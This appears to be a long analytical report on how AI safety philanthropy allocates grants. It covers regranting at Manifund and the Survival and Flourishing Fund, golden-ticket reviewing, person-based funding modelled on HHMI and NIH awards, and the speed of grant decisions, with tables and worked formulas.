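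Sharing a donor makes funders' judgements less independent, but sharing recommenders does so more. Moskovitz's money reaches grantees through Coefficient's staff, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders and Lightcone Commons, so a project that Coefficient turned down can still get some of it from people who see the project differently. That doesn't protect grantees if his fortune shrinks. Some of the recommenders also overlap, since Soares and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both worked for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and for Lightcone Commons in 2026 in that role.

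Funders could measure how often they agree. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the former Long-Term Future Fund, so two or more funders have often considered the same project. If they almost always reached the same decision independently, a new fund with similar staff would add little except money. Frequent disagreement would mean that applicants rejected by one funder have a real chance with another, though it wouldn't show which funder was right.

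## Giving individuals their own grant budgets

### Who gets a budget and who checks it

Regranting gives people more freedom than the S-Process, in which recommenders share one deadline and one pool of applications. A donor sets aside a budget for each of several people, called regrantors, and any of them can make a grant alone at any time. The funder sends the money directly to the recipient the regrantor chooses and subtracts the amount from that regrantor's budget.

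The FTX Future Fund pioneered this model in 2022, before FTX collapsed. Manifund says the fund spent about $100 million in six months, though that may include grants that didn't go through regrantors. Manifund started its own programme in 2023 with 14 regrantors, all volunteers. For 2025 it looked for people with good taste in projects, time to spare, and contacts in places or subjects that other funders cover poorly. Most of the regrantors it chose already work in the field, at organizations such as Google DeepMind. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, regrantors made 146 grants in the 2025 cycle, about three quarters of them for $10,000 or less. Some grants were a few hundred dollars for a trip to a conference.

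Manifund also gave one regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, the Falcon Fund to lead. The fund opened in April 2026 and had made five grants worth $140,000 by late September. Manifund describes it as an animal welfare fund with a particular interest in how transformative AI will affect animals, so only part of its work bears on AI safety.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs a much larger programme called Speculation Grants. It began in 2022 with about 20 volunteers and $4 million, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025, about 40 "Speculators" had a combined budget of about $20 million, all of it from Tallinn. Lightcone Commons has a similar role called "direct grantor", and each direct grantor's budget comes from the donor who invites them.

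| Programme | People | Budget for each | Total | Check before payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund, 2023 | 14 | $50,000–$400,000 | about $2M | Staff confirm that the grant is genuine, legal and within the mission |
| Manifund, 2025 | 13 | $100,000 or more | $2.0M given | Staff approval |
| Falcon Fund | 1 lead | $500,000 | $500,000 | Not published |
| Speculation Grants | about 40 | $400,000–$500,000 | about $20M | SFF makes the grant on the Speculator's advice |
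| Direct grants, Lightcone Commons | not published | set by the donor | not published | The donor chooses a review, a checklist or neither |

Speculators also control most entry to SFF's main round. A Speculation Grant guarantees that the recommenders will consider an application, and SFF says that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders can add applications without one, but rarely do. An applicant usually needs to convince one Speculator before a dozen recommenders will look at the project.

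If a grant turns out badly, the donor loses the money and the regrantor's reputation suffers. Manifund publishes each regrantor's name, the amount and usually the reasons, so anyone can see who was responsible. SFF's Speculators can stay anonymous, and only 18 of about 40 had agreed to be listed publicly by early 2025. SFF states that individuals chose these grants and that the grants may not match the fund's long-term vision, but they are still paid in SFF's name. For example, Manifund notes that SFF had already paid a Speculation Grant to the person whose recommendation it withdrew in 2026.

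### What one person may know

In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues wanted to find out whether studying how neural networks develop during training could help make AI safe. Evan Hubinger, a Manifund regrantor who had mentored Hoogland, and three others gave the group $143,200, its first research funding. The group became the research organization Timaeus. Any donor could have learned that Hubinger was a respected researcher, but few could have known which of his former students he would fund. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, considers this kind of private information the best reason to have regrantors. Richardson works for Manifund and chose this case as an example of success, so it shows how regranting can work but not how often it does.

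One person can also back something an institution would rather avoid. Hubinger and another regrantor, Joel Becker, gave $37,000 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Becker thought philanthropists stayed away from China partly for political reasons and partly because they knew too little about it. SFF's list of early Speculation Grants includes AI safety groups, a mathematics circle in Oregon and a cave exploration society. A committee with one agreed strategy would probably not have chosen all of them.

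Regranting also adds people to judge projects without requiring them to leave their jobs. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising appeal, argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. It offers no data, but the reasoning is plausible, since most people in a field know a few good projects that lack money. The same reasoning implies that budgets should be small. Manifund would need 300 regrantors with $100,000 each to match the $30 million a year that Muehlhauser expects of one new grantmaker.

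Even $100,000 may be more than some people can spend on projects that only they know about. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI testing organization Apollo Research, wanted to use his budget for individuals who study scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims. He then gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, to Lightcone Infrastructure, and explained that this was not the kind of thing he had meant to fund. Lightcone may well have deserved the money, but three other regrantors also gave to it in the same cycle, so Hobbhahn was not the only one who knew about it.

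Manifund hopes its regrantors will spend at least five hours a month on the work, but three of the first ten it announced for 2025 don't appear in the public list of that cycle's grants. One of the three was a grantmaker at Longview. Manifund had invited him partly because he could make grants that were too small for Longview or that Longview might not want to endorse in public. The programme still spent $2.0 million of its $2.1 million.

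### Friends, copied grants and harmful projects

People learn most about the projects of those they know well, so a regrantor's best information is often about people they have personal ties to. When Manifund launched its programme, a commenter objected that the partner of its founder, Chen, had received a $50,000 budget despite having little experience. Chen replied that the two of them had such budgets mainly so they could use their own website as regrantors do, and he invited readers to judge her grants. Manifund also says that many of its 2025 regrantors were once its grantees. SFF gave $100,000 to Roman Yampolskiy's research group in one of the early Speculation Grants, and Yampolskiy later became a Speculator.

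None of this shows that anyone made a bad grant. But if regrantors stepped aside whenever they knew the applicant, they would lose the advantage that justifies giving them a budget. The remaining option is to disclose these relationships, as Lauren Mangla did when she mentioned in her public reasons for giving Lightcone $50,000 that her employer was working with it on new projects.

Regrantors also tend to fund the same projects. Of the eight projects that received the most money in the 2025 cycle, seven had more than one regrantor, though in six of the eight one person supplied more than half of the regranted money. Forethought, which studies how to handle a transition to superintelligent AI, got $365,000 from five regrantors. In March 2026, four regrantors gave $10,000 each to the same project on public oversight of AI. Duplication wastes little money if the project needs the full amount,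 but it can mislead a donor who assumes that four backers formed their opinions independently. After Hubinger endorsed Timaeus, two of its other three regrantors added money because they trusted his judgement, according to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*.

With regranting, as in the S-Process, one mistaken enthusiast is enough to fund a harmful project, and regranting lets more people act alone. If 40 Speculators each had a 1% chance of making such a mistake, and their errors were independent, there would be a 33% chance that at least one of them made it. SFF expects Speculators to tell one another about their decisions but gives them no veto over each other's choices. Manifund's staff can stop a grant that is illegal or outside the mission, but this would catch fraud more easily than a well-meant project that speeds up dangerous research.

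One commenter at Manifund's launch, who had worked with both the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX regrantors, thought he made better grants in a team. Chen preferred speed for grants under about $20,000 but agreed that voting made sense above perhaps $100,000. A funder could also announce each larger grant to the other regrantors two days before paying it and ask only for evidence of possible harm. This would barely delay the money, and an unpopular project could still go ahead.

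### How a later round pays back an early grant

A Speculation Grant is partly an advance on money the project may receive later. Let Y be the early grant and Z the amount that the next S-Process round recommends. After the round, the project receives a further

max(0, Z − Y).

If a Speculator gives an institute $50,000 and the round recommends $120,000, the institute gets another $70,000. If the round recommends nothing, the institute keeps the $50,000. In one round worth $21.3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund counted a combined $2.51 million beyond what the round had recommended, made up of Speculation Grants and a separate gift from Tallinn to MIT. So Speculators sometimes give a project more than the recommenders later think it should have, though we can't tell from the combined figure how much more.

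SFF also uses the round to decide how much budget the Speculator gets back, through a device it calls an impact future. The recommenders' value curves show how much good the early grant did per dollar, compared with the best dollar Tallinn gave in the round. Tallinn then decides how much budget to return to the Speculators in total, and the software divides it in proportion to the value of their grants. In SFF's example, a Speculator starts with $200,000 and gives away $50,000. The recommenders think this grant did as much good as $33,000 spent as well as the round's best dollar. If Tallinn returns three times the combined value of all the early grants, the Speculator gets back $99,000 and has $249,000 to give next time.

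More generally, let g be the size of the grant, v its value per dollar (at most 1) and n the multiple that Tallinn's total implies. The budget then changes by

g × (n × v − 1).

With n = 3, a grant increases a Speculator's budget if v is above one third. This rewards Speculators for finding projects that the recommenders will rate highly, and it reduces the budgets of those whose grants the recommenders rate poorly. If a Speculator is also a recommender, the software excludes their own valuations.

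The same formula discourages some of the grants where the case for individual discretion is strongest. If a Speculator advances $50,000 to a well-known group that the round is almost certain to fund generously (v = 0.9), the Speculator gains $85,000 of budget, although the group receives the same total and only gets some of it sooner. If the $50,000 goes instead to an odd project with a 20% chance of reaching 0.9 and an 80% chance of 0, the expected value per dollar is 0.18. The Speculator then loses $23,000 of budget on average, even if nobody else would ever have funded the project.

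Early money can still matter a lot to a group about to run out of funds. An unusual project may also use the months before the round to produce results that persuade the recommenders, and then the Speculator gains from having found it. SFF leaves Speculators free to fund things the recommenders are unlikely to value, but anyone who often does so will have less to give each year. Over time the formula moves budget towards people who predict the recommenders' opinions well, which is useful only to the extent that the recommenders are right.

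Lightcone Commons has a simpler rule. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into the grantor's budget. If the project gets nothing in that round, the budget stays $10,000 smaller. A grantor with a $100,000 budget can therefore make about 100 such grants, on average, to projects that each have a 90% chance of being funded in the round, but only about 11 to projects with a 10% chance.

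Direct grants are meant partly to insure projects against failing to win money in the round, but the rule makes this insurance cheapest for the projects that need it least. The platform encourages donors to correct for this by partly refunding grants to projects that narrowly missed winning, and by enlarging the budgets of grantors whose choices look excellent in hindsight. It also now hopes to hold a round every month, in which case an advance would save an applicant only a few weeks of waiting.

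### Testing the lone enthusiast

Some science funders let one person overrule a panel without giving anyone a separate budget. Under a golden ticket, a single reviewer can advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Supporters believe that an enthusiastic reviewer may have noticed something that is lost when the agency averages the scores. In one set of Swiss data, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line, so they could have been candidates for a golden ticket. The US National Science Foundation has proposed golden-ticket trials in its 2027 budget request.

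In a September 2026 preprint, Wang tested the idea on the 10,625 rejected machine-learning papers in his dataset. He supposed that each year's conference could accept 10% more papers, and used several rules to choose the extra papers from the rejected ones. He compared how often other researchers cited the chosen papers over the next two years. He expressed citations as a percentile among that year's submissions, so a paper at the 60th percentile had more citations than 60% of them.

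To find papers with one unusual supporter, he measured the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. Scores of 8, 4 and 4 have the same average as 6, 5 and 5, but a gap of 4 instead of 1. He then adjusted the gap for the panel mean and the number of reviewers, so the ranking would reflect one reviewer's enthusiasm rather than the paper's general standing. The table shows how many percentile points each rule gained over a random draw.

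| Rule for filling the extra places | Gain over a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest panel mean | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Widest spread of scores | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Unusual support from one reviewer | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Ranking by panel mean beat ranking by one reviewer's unusual support by 7.75 points, with an interval from 4.35 to 11.09. When the extra places equalled 10% of accepted papers, unusual support did about as well as a lottery, meaning within 5 points either way. This did not hold at 5%, where the estimate was less precise. Wang chose the 5-point margin after seeing preliminary results.

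The 7.75-point loss probably overstates the harm a real golden ticket would do. The unusual-support rule ignores whether the other reviewers thought a paper decent or terrible, but a reviewer with a single ticket might well consider that. Choosing papers by their highest single score did nearly as well as choosing by the panel mean, but mostly because papers with one very high score also tend to have good averages. Once Wang adjusted for this, the advantage over a lottery disappeared.

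He also matched papers from the same year with the same average score and number of reviewers. In each pair, one paper had at least one score above that year's estimated acceptance threshold and the other had none. In the 698 pairs with known citations for both papers, the difference in citations was 0.17 points, with an interval from −2.60 to 2.76. Among papers with equal averages, having a score above the threshold did not clearly predict later success.

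Average citations are a weak test of golden tickets, because a rule could catch the few exceptional projects that defenders hope for without raising the average. The supporters may also have been right about some of the 30.2% of papers whose citations Wang couldn't trace. The public scores may include changes that reviewers made after discussion, and some early enthusiasts could have lowered their scores by then. Reviewers could also give one paper an 8 without losing the chance to give another the same score, but someone with one ticket a year has to decide which proposal deserves it most.

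### What the Villum Experiment could show

Since 2017, each reviewer in the Villum Experiment, a programme of the Danish foundation Villum Fonden, has had a decisive vote that can guarantee funding for one proposal per round, and reviewers do use these votes. Bloch and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed grantees about how they saw risk. The answers can show whether researchers felt free to try uncertain work, but not whether reviewers used their votes to pick better projects than the panel's next choices.

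The foundation has the records to follow three further groups: projects that won through a decisive vote, projects that won on their ordinary scores, and proposals that lost. Comparing winners with losers would mix the reviewers' judgement with the effect of the money, because funded projects should produce more whatever their quality. For a few rounds, the foundation could instead split the places outside the normal ranking equally between proposals chosen by decisive votes and the next proposals in the ranking. Because both groups would have grants, any difference in their results would come mainly from how the foundation chose them. The foundation would need enough projects to compare the rare great successes as well as the average results.

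### Finding a project or overruling a panel

Wang's result applies most directly to a regrantor who picks from a shared list of applications, such as those on Manifund and Lightcone Commons. Several funders may already have read a project there and passed over it, so one more person's enthusiasm is weak evidence that the others were wrong. Regrantors are aware of this danger. Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship on the grounds that it had "fallen through the cracks" of existing funding, so he thought other funders had missed it rather than rejected it.

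The result is much weaker evidence about projects that a regrantor finds. Nanda asked Forethought to apply before giving it $200,000, and Hubinger knew Hoogland as his student. In such cases there may be no panel to overrule, and without the regrantor a project might have started months later or not at all. ARPA-E's directors, whose preference for divisive proposals did not significantly worsen short-term results, fall between the two situations. They chose from proposals that a panel had scored, but they knew their field and could talk to the teams.

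To separate regrantors' skill at finding good projects from their skill at choosing among them, a funder would need to record, before each grant, how the regrantor found the project and whether any other funder had turned it down. Three outside reviewers could then score these projects, mixed with others the regrantors had declined, without knowing which had been funded. If the grants with poor scores later did as well as those with good scores, the regrantors would probably know something the reviewers had missed. If regrants did well only when the regrantor had found the project personally, the funder could pay scouts to find projects and let a panel choose among them, although applicants would then wait longer.

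Manifund's 201 regranted projects are probably too few to settle the question, especially if a handful of successes account for most of the value. SFF could answer it more easily because its recommenders already put a value on every Speculation Grant that enters a round. It would only have to ask Speculators how they found each project and check some years later whether the recommenders' valuations were right.

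## Funding people rather than projects

Person-based funding supports a researcher for several years without tying the money to a specified project. Some science funders choose researchers this way, usually based on a long record. Evan Hubinger also relied on his knowledge of the person when he gave Jesse Hoogland's group its first research money, but he had a much shorter record to judge. He knew Hoogland, but the group had produced little work.

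The best-known example is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American nonprofit that employs biomedical scientists who stay at their own universities. The NIH funds scientists in its own laboratories in a similar way. According to *Research Funding*, the NIH usually judges these scientists on recent accomplishments, but it spends about ten times as much on outside scientists, who have to write proposals for future work.

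### The Howard Hughes comparison

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who relied on NIH grants and had each won a prestigious early-career prize. HHMI picks people who are already doing unusually well, so ordinary NIH grantees would have been a poor comparison.

The prizewinners still weren't identical to the appointees, so the economists made two adjustments. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their career up to that point, and gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the appointees. They then compared how much each group changed:

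effect = (H after − H before) − (C after − C before),

where H is the average output of the HHMI scientists and C that of the weighted comparison group. If the HHMI scientists went from two highly cited papers each to five, while the others went from two to three and a half, the estimated effect would be one and a half papers.

Judging by the comparison, HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than they would have without the appointment, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more failures, meaning papers cited less than their least cited work from before the appointment. The subject keywords of their papers changed more after the appointment and were newer. The 96% is an increase in the number of papers, and one scientist can write several, so it doesn't show that scientists were 96% more likely to produce breakthrough work, as an essay quoted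 by the science blog Nintil reported.

The best evidence that HHMI didn't simply pick people who were about to succeed anyway is that their failures rose by 35%, when they should have become rarer. However, that rise is roughly what one would expect from people who publish 39% more. Adjusting for their higher output suggests that the share of failures hardly changed, while the share of great successes rose by about 40% (1.96 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 1.41). That fits scientists taking bigger risks, but it also fits HHMI having noticed ambitious people whose best ideas were not yet in print. The statistical adjustments can't rule out the second explanation because they use only what appears in a scientist's record.

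### Long terms and tolerance of failure

HHMI appointees have longer to work than NIH grantees, are less likely to lose their funding after an early failure, and can change course without asking. They also get more money, a prestigious title, and expert feedback when their appointment comes up for renewal. The study measured the combined effect of these differences, so a funder that copies only one of them can't assume it will get a proportional share of the benefit.

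Some parts may do nothing alone. Suppose a scientist's present work yields 10 units of results a year. A new line of work has a 20% chance of yielding 30 a year and an 80% chance of yielding nothing, and it takes a year to find out which. If the scientist may return to the old work after a failure, trying the new line for a total of T years of support yields on average

0.2 × 30T + 0.8 × 10(T − 1) = 14T − 8,

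compared with 10T for staying put. If a bad first year ends the funding, trying it yields only 6T.

| Years of support | Stay with the old work | Try the new line, may return | Try the new line, failure ends funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| 5 | 50 | 62 | 30 |

On these numbers, exploring is worthwhile only if the support both lasts more than two years and continues after a failure. A sensible scientist would stick with the old work under a five-year grant with a strict review after the first year, or under a very forgiving one-year grant. Azoulay told MIT News that researchers have to believe nobody will punish them for a short-term failure, and that belief is harder to create than a longer contract.

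HHMI doesn't tolerate failure indefinitely. It reappointed about 80% of its investigators after five years, according to Anderson (2013), in *Evaluation of the NIH Director's Pioneer Award Program‐DP1*, and they stayed for 15 years on average. *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding* lists current terms of seven years or more.

### What money explains in the Pioneer Award

In 2004 the NIH began its own version of person-based funding, the Pioneer Awards, which then paid $500,000 a year for five years. Many researchers had complained that the agency's standard project grant, the R01, discouraged risk by requiring detailed experimental plans and preliminary data, according to NIH's *Pioneer Comparison Evaluations*. Pioneer applicants wrote a five-page essay, supplied three letters of reference and submitted no budget, and a panel interviewed the finalists. Winners had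 to spend at least 51% of their research effort on the work, which had to differ substantially from anything they had done before.

The Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI), a research centre that advises the US government, compared the 35 winners of NIH Pioneer grants from 2004 to 2006 with several other groups, including R01 holders in similar fields and at similar institutions and career stages. Anderson, who directed the NIH division responsible for the Pioneer programme, reports that Pioneer grants each led to more papers than the matched R01s, and in more prominent journals. But the R01s' combined budget was only about half as large, and papers per dollar were about the same.

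STPI also asked 94 experts to rate up to five of each researcher's most important papers, after removing acknowledgements that revealed the funder. The experts rated the Pioneer winners' papers as clearly more innovative and influential. This is the best evidence in the evaluation that something other than volume improved. However, a larger budget can raise these ratings without improving the average paper, because a laboratory that publishes more has more papers to choose from. If each submits five papers, a laboratory that publishes 40 is rated on the best eighth of its work, while one that publishes 20 is rated on the best quarter.

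The Pioneer winners can also be compared with 39 HHMI investigators, because both programmes gave scientists freedom. HHMI's scientists published more and had more citations in total, but papers and citations per dollar were about the same, and the experts saw no clear difference in innovation or influence. STPI estimated that HHMI paid around $960,000 a year per scientist, compared with about $600,000 for a Pioneer winner. Renewable support may therefore add less than HHMI's admirers think, or HHMI's scientists may have needed less encouragement to take risks because they already worked on risky problems. STPI didn't match the two groups on their earlier careers, so the data fit either explanation.

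None of these comparisons eliminates selection bias. A panel had interviewed the Pioneer finalists and preferred some of them for reasons the data don't include. STPI used a stronger design to evaluate the NIH's New Innovator Award, which supports scientists within ten years of their last degree or medical residency. It compared 115 winners with 120 applicants who had scored well in review but received no award. Both groups had wanted the same grant and impressed the same reviewers, although the winners may have impressed them more.

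### Newcomers, short horizons and loose grants

*Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* recommends that philanthropists make long, flexible awards and cites HHMI as the model. Whether this applies to AI safety depends largely on whether the people, the timetable and the existing grants resemble those in the study.

In its 2005 competition, HHMI chose from an elite group of researchers nominated by presidents and deans at 200 leading institutions. Reviewers could read years of each candidate's published work. *Five suggestions for substantial NIH reforms* argues that funders can judge new investigators on people too, because excellent work as both a doctoral student and a postdoctoral researcher is a strong record. But many AI safety applicants have no doctoral or postdoctoral work to judge. A typical newcomer might have a degree, a few months in a training programme and one unfinished paper.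 Even the NIH's award for the youngest group is meant for exceptional junior scientists (Tinkle, Han and colleagues, 2020, *Final Report of the Evaluation of the NIH Early Independence Award Initiative*) and goes to people ready to run independent research.

Freedom may also help newcomers less than it helped HHMI's scientists, who could use it well because they knew which lines of work in their fields were exhausted. Someone six months into AI safety may spend three years of unrestricted funding on an idea that others abandoned, and would probably have learned more from a demanding mentor.

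Funding people suits career changers better. A security engineer or an economist has a long record in another field, which a funder can use as evidence of ability even when the applicant's first AI safety proposal is clumsy. *The troubles with peer review* argues that judging scientists on past work lets them change fields without first proving themselves in the new one. That would be valuable here, because NIH reviewers appear to penalize scientists who change direction. The funder would still have to judge whether the applicant understands the new problem.

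AI safety also differs in its timescales. In the worked example, exploring became worthwhile only after two years, which is late for a funder who expects transformative AI soon. But the example assumes that learning an idea has failed takes a year, and some experiments on AI models give an answer in weeks. If a researcher could tell within three months whether a new line of research worked, a one-year grant would contain four such periods, enough to make exploring worthwhile. Long grants therefore seem most useful for slow work, such as alignment theory or building expertise in a government, which is also the work most likely to finish too late if transformative AI arrives soon.

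The hardest condition to meet is a similar comparison group. The R01 holders needed preliminary data and a detailed plan, and they could lose their renewal after a poor result. In AI safety, a grantmaker may ask a promising researcher what they would do with a million dollars, and 80,000 Hours lists an unrestricted grant as one of the ordinary options. Removing the project requirement changes nothing if the grant never really had one. Small grantees often lack security. BlueDot Impact's Seed Grants, for instance, cover 6 to 12 months, so a recipient can change the plan freely but has little time to recover if it fails. The part of the HHMI package most likely to be new in AI safety is an assurance that funding will continue after a failed first attempt.

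### What AI safety schemes pay for

The table compares HHMI's terms with those of four kinds of support in AI safety. "General support" funds an organization as a whole, and the figures in that column are for Coefficient's grant to BlueDot.

| Feature | HHMI | GTR AI Safety Fund | Doctoral fellowships | Career transition grants | General support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Scientists with strong records | Individuals and young organizations | Students at the start of research | People moving into the field | Organizations |
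| Length | Five years at first, usually renewed | From initial funding to several years | Usually several years | Until the person has made the move | Three years |
| Early failure | Tolerated | No published policy | Tolerated if the degree stays on course | Risky, since income stops | Tolerated until renewal |
| Freedom to change course | High | Not stated | Shared with a supervisor | High within the move | High for the leaders |
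| Feedback | Expert review at renewal | Advice and introductions | A supervisor | Varies | From yearly to every two weeks |
| Prestige | Very high | New fund | Varies | Low | Depends on the funder |
| Money | About $600,000 a year plus salary and equipment | Not published | Tuition and living costs | BlueDot: up to $200,000 | About $8.5 million a year |

The GTR AI Safety Fund comes closest to HHMI in its stated aim. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, launched it in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years (roughly €7 million to €17 million a year). Manifund describes it as funding people at any career stage rather than set projects. In *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million to Reduce Risks* (2026), GTR Foundation promises support tailored to each recipient, from money for research or computing power to several years of help building an organization.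 Others can nominate candidates.

But applicants also send a proposal of one to three pages, so the plan still matters somewhat. The past grantees named in the announcement are all organizations, including Apollo Research and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, although the foundation says it has supported individuals too. The announcement doesn't specify whether a researcher who abandons the original plan may keep the money. A promise to allow this would be easy to add, and it would bring the fund closer to HHMI than its description of itself does.

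Doctoral fellowships combine long-term funding with close supervision. A student with outside money depends less on a supervisor's grants, and so has more say over the topic. However, HHMI's investigators are established scientists, while doctoral students have little track record, so the funder must choose them on grades, references and perhaps one project. The Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral fellowship and is taking no applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme. Timing is a problem for any such fellowship, because a student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 finishes in 2032.

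Career transition grants go to individuals but pay for a specific change. BlueDot took over Coefficient's career transition programme in September 2026. It decides on grants quickly, and they generally start at $20,000. Halcyon Futures, which starts and funds organizations, offers up to $500,000 and says it has supported 200 career transitions. Recipients can usually revise their reading list or research topic, but they must find a job or another grant before the money ends. This encourages them to choose projects that will impress their next employer, which is close to the incentive HHMI tries to remove.

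Before it closed, the Long-Term Future Fund had begun to favour mid-career people and those with some training over complete beginners. Usually more than two thirds of each group from MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, applied to it. Funding newcomers who have trained with a mentor is a sensible way to make person-based funding work for them, since a mentor who has watched someone do research for some months knows much more about their ability than an interviewer can. It also gives mentors a lot of power over who stays in the field.

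General support gives freedom to an organization's leaders. When BlueDot received its grant from Coefficient in 2025, its main work was training. A year later it was making grants on a large scale, had moved its headquarters to San Francisco and planned to grow from 20 people to about 50. A grant tied to a list of courses would have made these changes harder, though Coefficient made a further grant for the transition programme. Even with general support, an organization's researchers may still be on one-year contracts with a fixed task. The HHMI result is about scientists who controlled their own work, so it supports unrestricted grants to a research group only if the group passes that freedom on to its staff.

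Feedback varies most. 80,000 Hours reports that a grantmaker may talk to a grantee every other week or once a year. Some grantmakers have also advised grantees on running an organization or found them board members, which is more than an ordinary project grant offers. But several grantmakers described grantees who were shocked to lose their funding, even though the grantmaker thought the warnings had been clear. A researcher who doesn't know how the funder sees their work can't tell whether it is safe to take another risk, even if the funder means to be tolerant.

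### Choosing by acquaintance

When applicants have short track records, funders who choose people rather than projects rely on personal acquaintance, as regrantors do. A newcomer from Lagos or São Paulo with no contacts in the field then needs a much stronger application than someone who shared a house with a grantee in Berkeley.

Grantmakers can reply that references contain information no proposal would. 80,000 Hours gives an example, blended from real cases, of an applicant whose last project collapsed after they screamed at their subordinates, but who has since had anger management training and seems to get on with a new team. Someone about to give the applicant $2 million and ten employees ought to know this, and former colleagues can tell them. Grantmakers also seek out neutral experts, because applicants may present themselves too favourably.

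I would be a mistake to treat every personal judgement as equally informative, though.

80,000 Hours often hears grantmakers say a candidate wouldn't come across well on Capitol Hill. That may be a fair prediction about someone who wants to lobby Congress, but it can also reflect the candidate's accent, class or manner. A former manager's account of how someone handled a failed experiment is better evidence, because it describes something the manager saw.

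Even very good references can miss most of the excellent people. Suppose 200 people want funding and 40 of them are excellent. The grantmaker's contacts know 50 people in the pool, including 10 of the excellent ones. References identify 80% of the excellent people in that group, while written applications identify only 40% of the excellent people outside it. With either method, the grantmaker wrongly approves 10% of the people who aren't excellent.

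| Group | Excellent people funded | Others funded | Share of grants that go to excellent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to contacts (50) | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Unknown (150) | 12 | 12 | 50% |

A funder that looked only at its average result would keep funding its contacts and miss 32 of the 40 excellent people. That choice is reasonable when money is scarce, but much harder to defend when, as Coefficient believes, the field has more money than people who can use it well.

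HHMI relied on insiders too, since deans and presidents decided whom to nominate, but its reviewers could then check the nomination against the nominee's published papers. AI safety funders could create a substitute for that record by paying for a small piece of work first and basing the longer grant on the result. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept human correction, takes a related approach by giving prizes for existing work. It had paid out $75,000 in these prizes by the end of September 2026, according to Manifund. A judge can assess a finished paper without having met its author, but the prizes only reach people who could afford to do the work unpaid.

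A short paid trial avoids that difficulty. A funder could offer three months' pay to twenty applicants, ten with references from people it trusts and ten without, and have outside researchers judge the work without knowing who did it. If the applicants without references did nearly as well, the funder would have good reason to consider more people outside its network. If they did much worse, it would have better evidence for relying on references than any AI safety funder has yet published.

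## Fast decisions, grant length and the cost of applying

### Fast Grants and its survey

A three-month paid trial makes sense only if the funder can approve it in much less than three months. Fast Grants, an emergency programme for COVID-19 research, is the best-known example of a funder moving that quickly. Its organizers describe it in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), an article on the website of the venture capital firm a16z. In spring 2020, they found that leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could redirect their existing grants to the pandemic. The organizers launched the programme about ten days after having the idea.

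The application form took less than 30 minutes to complete, and the organizers aimed to answer within 48 hours. They expected a few hundred applications at most but received 4,000 within a week. Over the year they raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants. They met the 48-hour target in the first round. Later rounds took up to two weeks, when they often had earlier results to check.

Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, handled more than 6,000 applications, each working perhaps 20 to 40 hours. That is four to eight minutes of reviewer time per application. Enthusiasm from one or two reviewers could be enough to win a grant. They could work this fast partly because applicants had to be scientists who ran their own research programmes and were already studying COVID-19, so reviewers seldom had to judge whether an applicant could do research at all. An AI safety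 funder that supports newcomers has to assess their research ability first.

The organizers later surveyed the recipients, and 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, while 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without it. This is weak evidence, because recipients had reason to be kind to a funder that had helped them, and the article doesn't give the number of respondents. The survey also left out the thousands of rejected applicants, who could have served as a control group. If many of them found other money within weeks, the 64% is far too high. The organizers suspect that most recipients would have raised the money eventually, and their best guess is that some important work happened about six months sooner.

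The organizers of Fast Grants also learned that fast funding helps only when lack of money is what is delaying a project. They funded several drug trials, but very few took place, mostly because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them. An independent AI safety researcher who needs only a laptop can start the day after a grant arrives, but a new organization may still have to register as a charity, recruit staff and arrange visas. AI safety funders have copied the speed of Fast Grants, but none appears to have measured its effects.

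The evidence on the harm from waiting is better. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examined laboratories whose main grant the NIH had agreed to renew. In over a fifth of cases, the new money arrived more than 30 days late. The study used tax records to compare staff at the laboratories with late funding to staff at similar laboratories that had no gap.

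In laboratories with only one such grant, a gap made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. Roughly half of those people seem to have left the country permanently. The effect was twice as large for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Faculty and laboratories with several grants were unaffected. Gaps longer than 90 days had no larger effect than shorter ones.

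An AI safety researcher who lives on a single grant is in much the same position as those trainees, so this result probably holds in the same direction, though the size of the effect may differ. AI companies can offer a researcher with no income a well-paid job at once, so a funding gap could hurt the funder more and the researcher less.

### Stated and actual decision times

The table compares the times that AI safety funders state with what Manifund could find out about their record by 1 November 2026.

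| Funder | Stated time | Record |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, Rapid Grants | No separate target listed | 5 days on average |
| Manifund | Days | No average listed |
| Transformative AI Fund | 6–8 weeks | Applicants see a warning of longer waits |
| Coefficient Giving, capacity-building call | Within 3 months | No average listed |
| Schmidt Sciences, two calls that closed in May | Summer 2026 | No awards announced |
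| Lightcone Commons, first round | Around 23 October | One grantee known, no list published |

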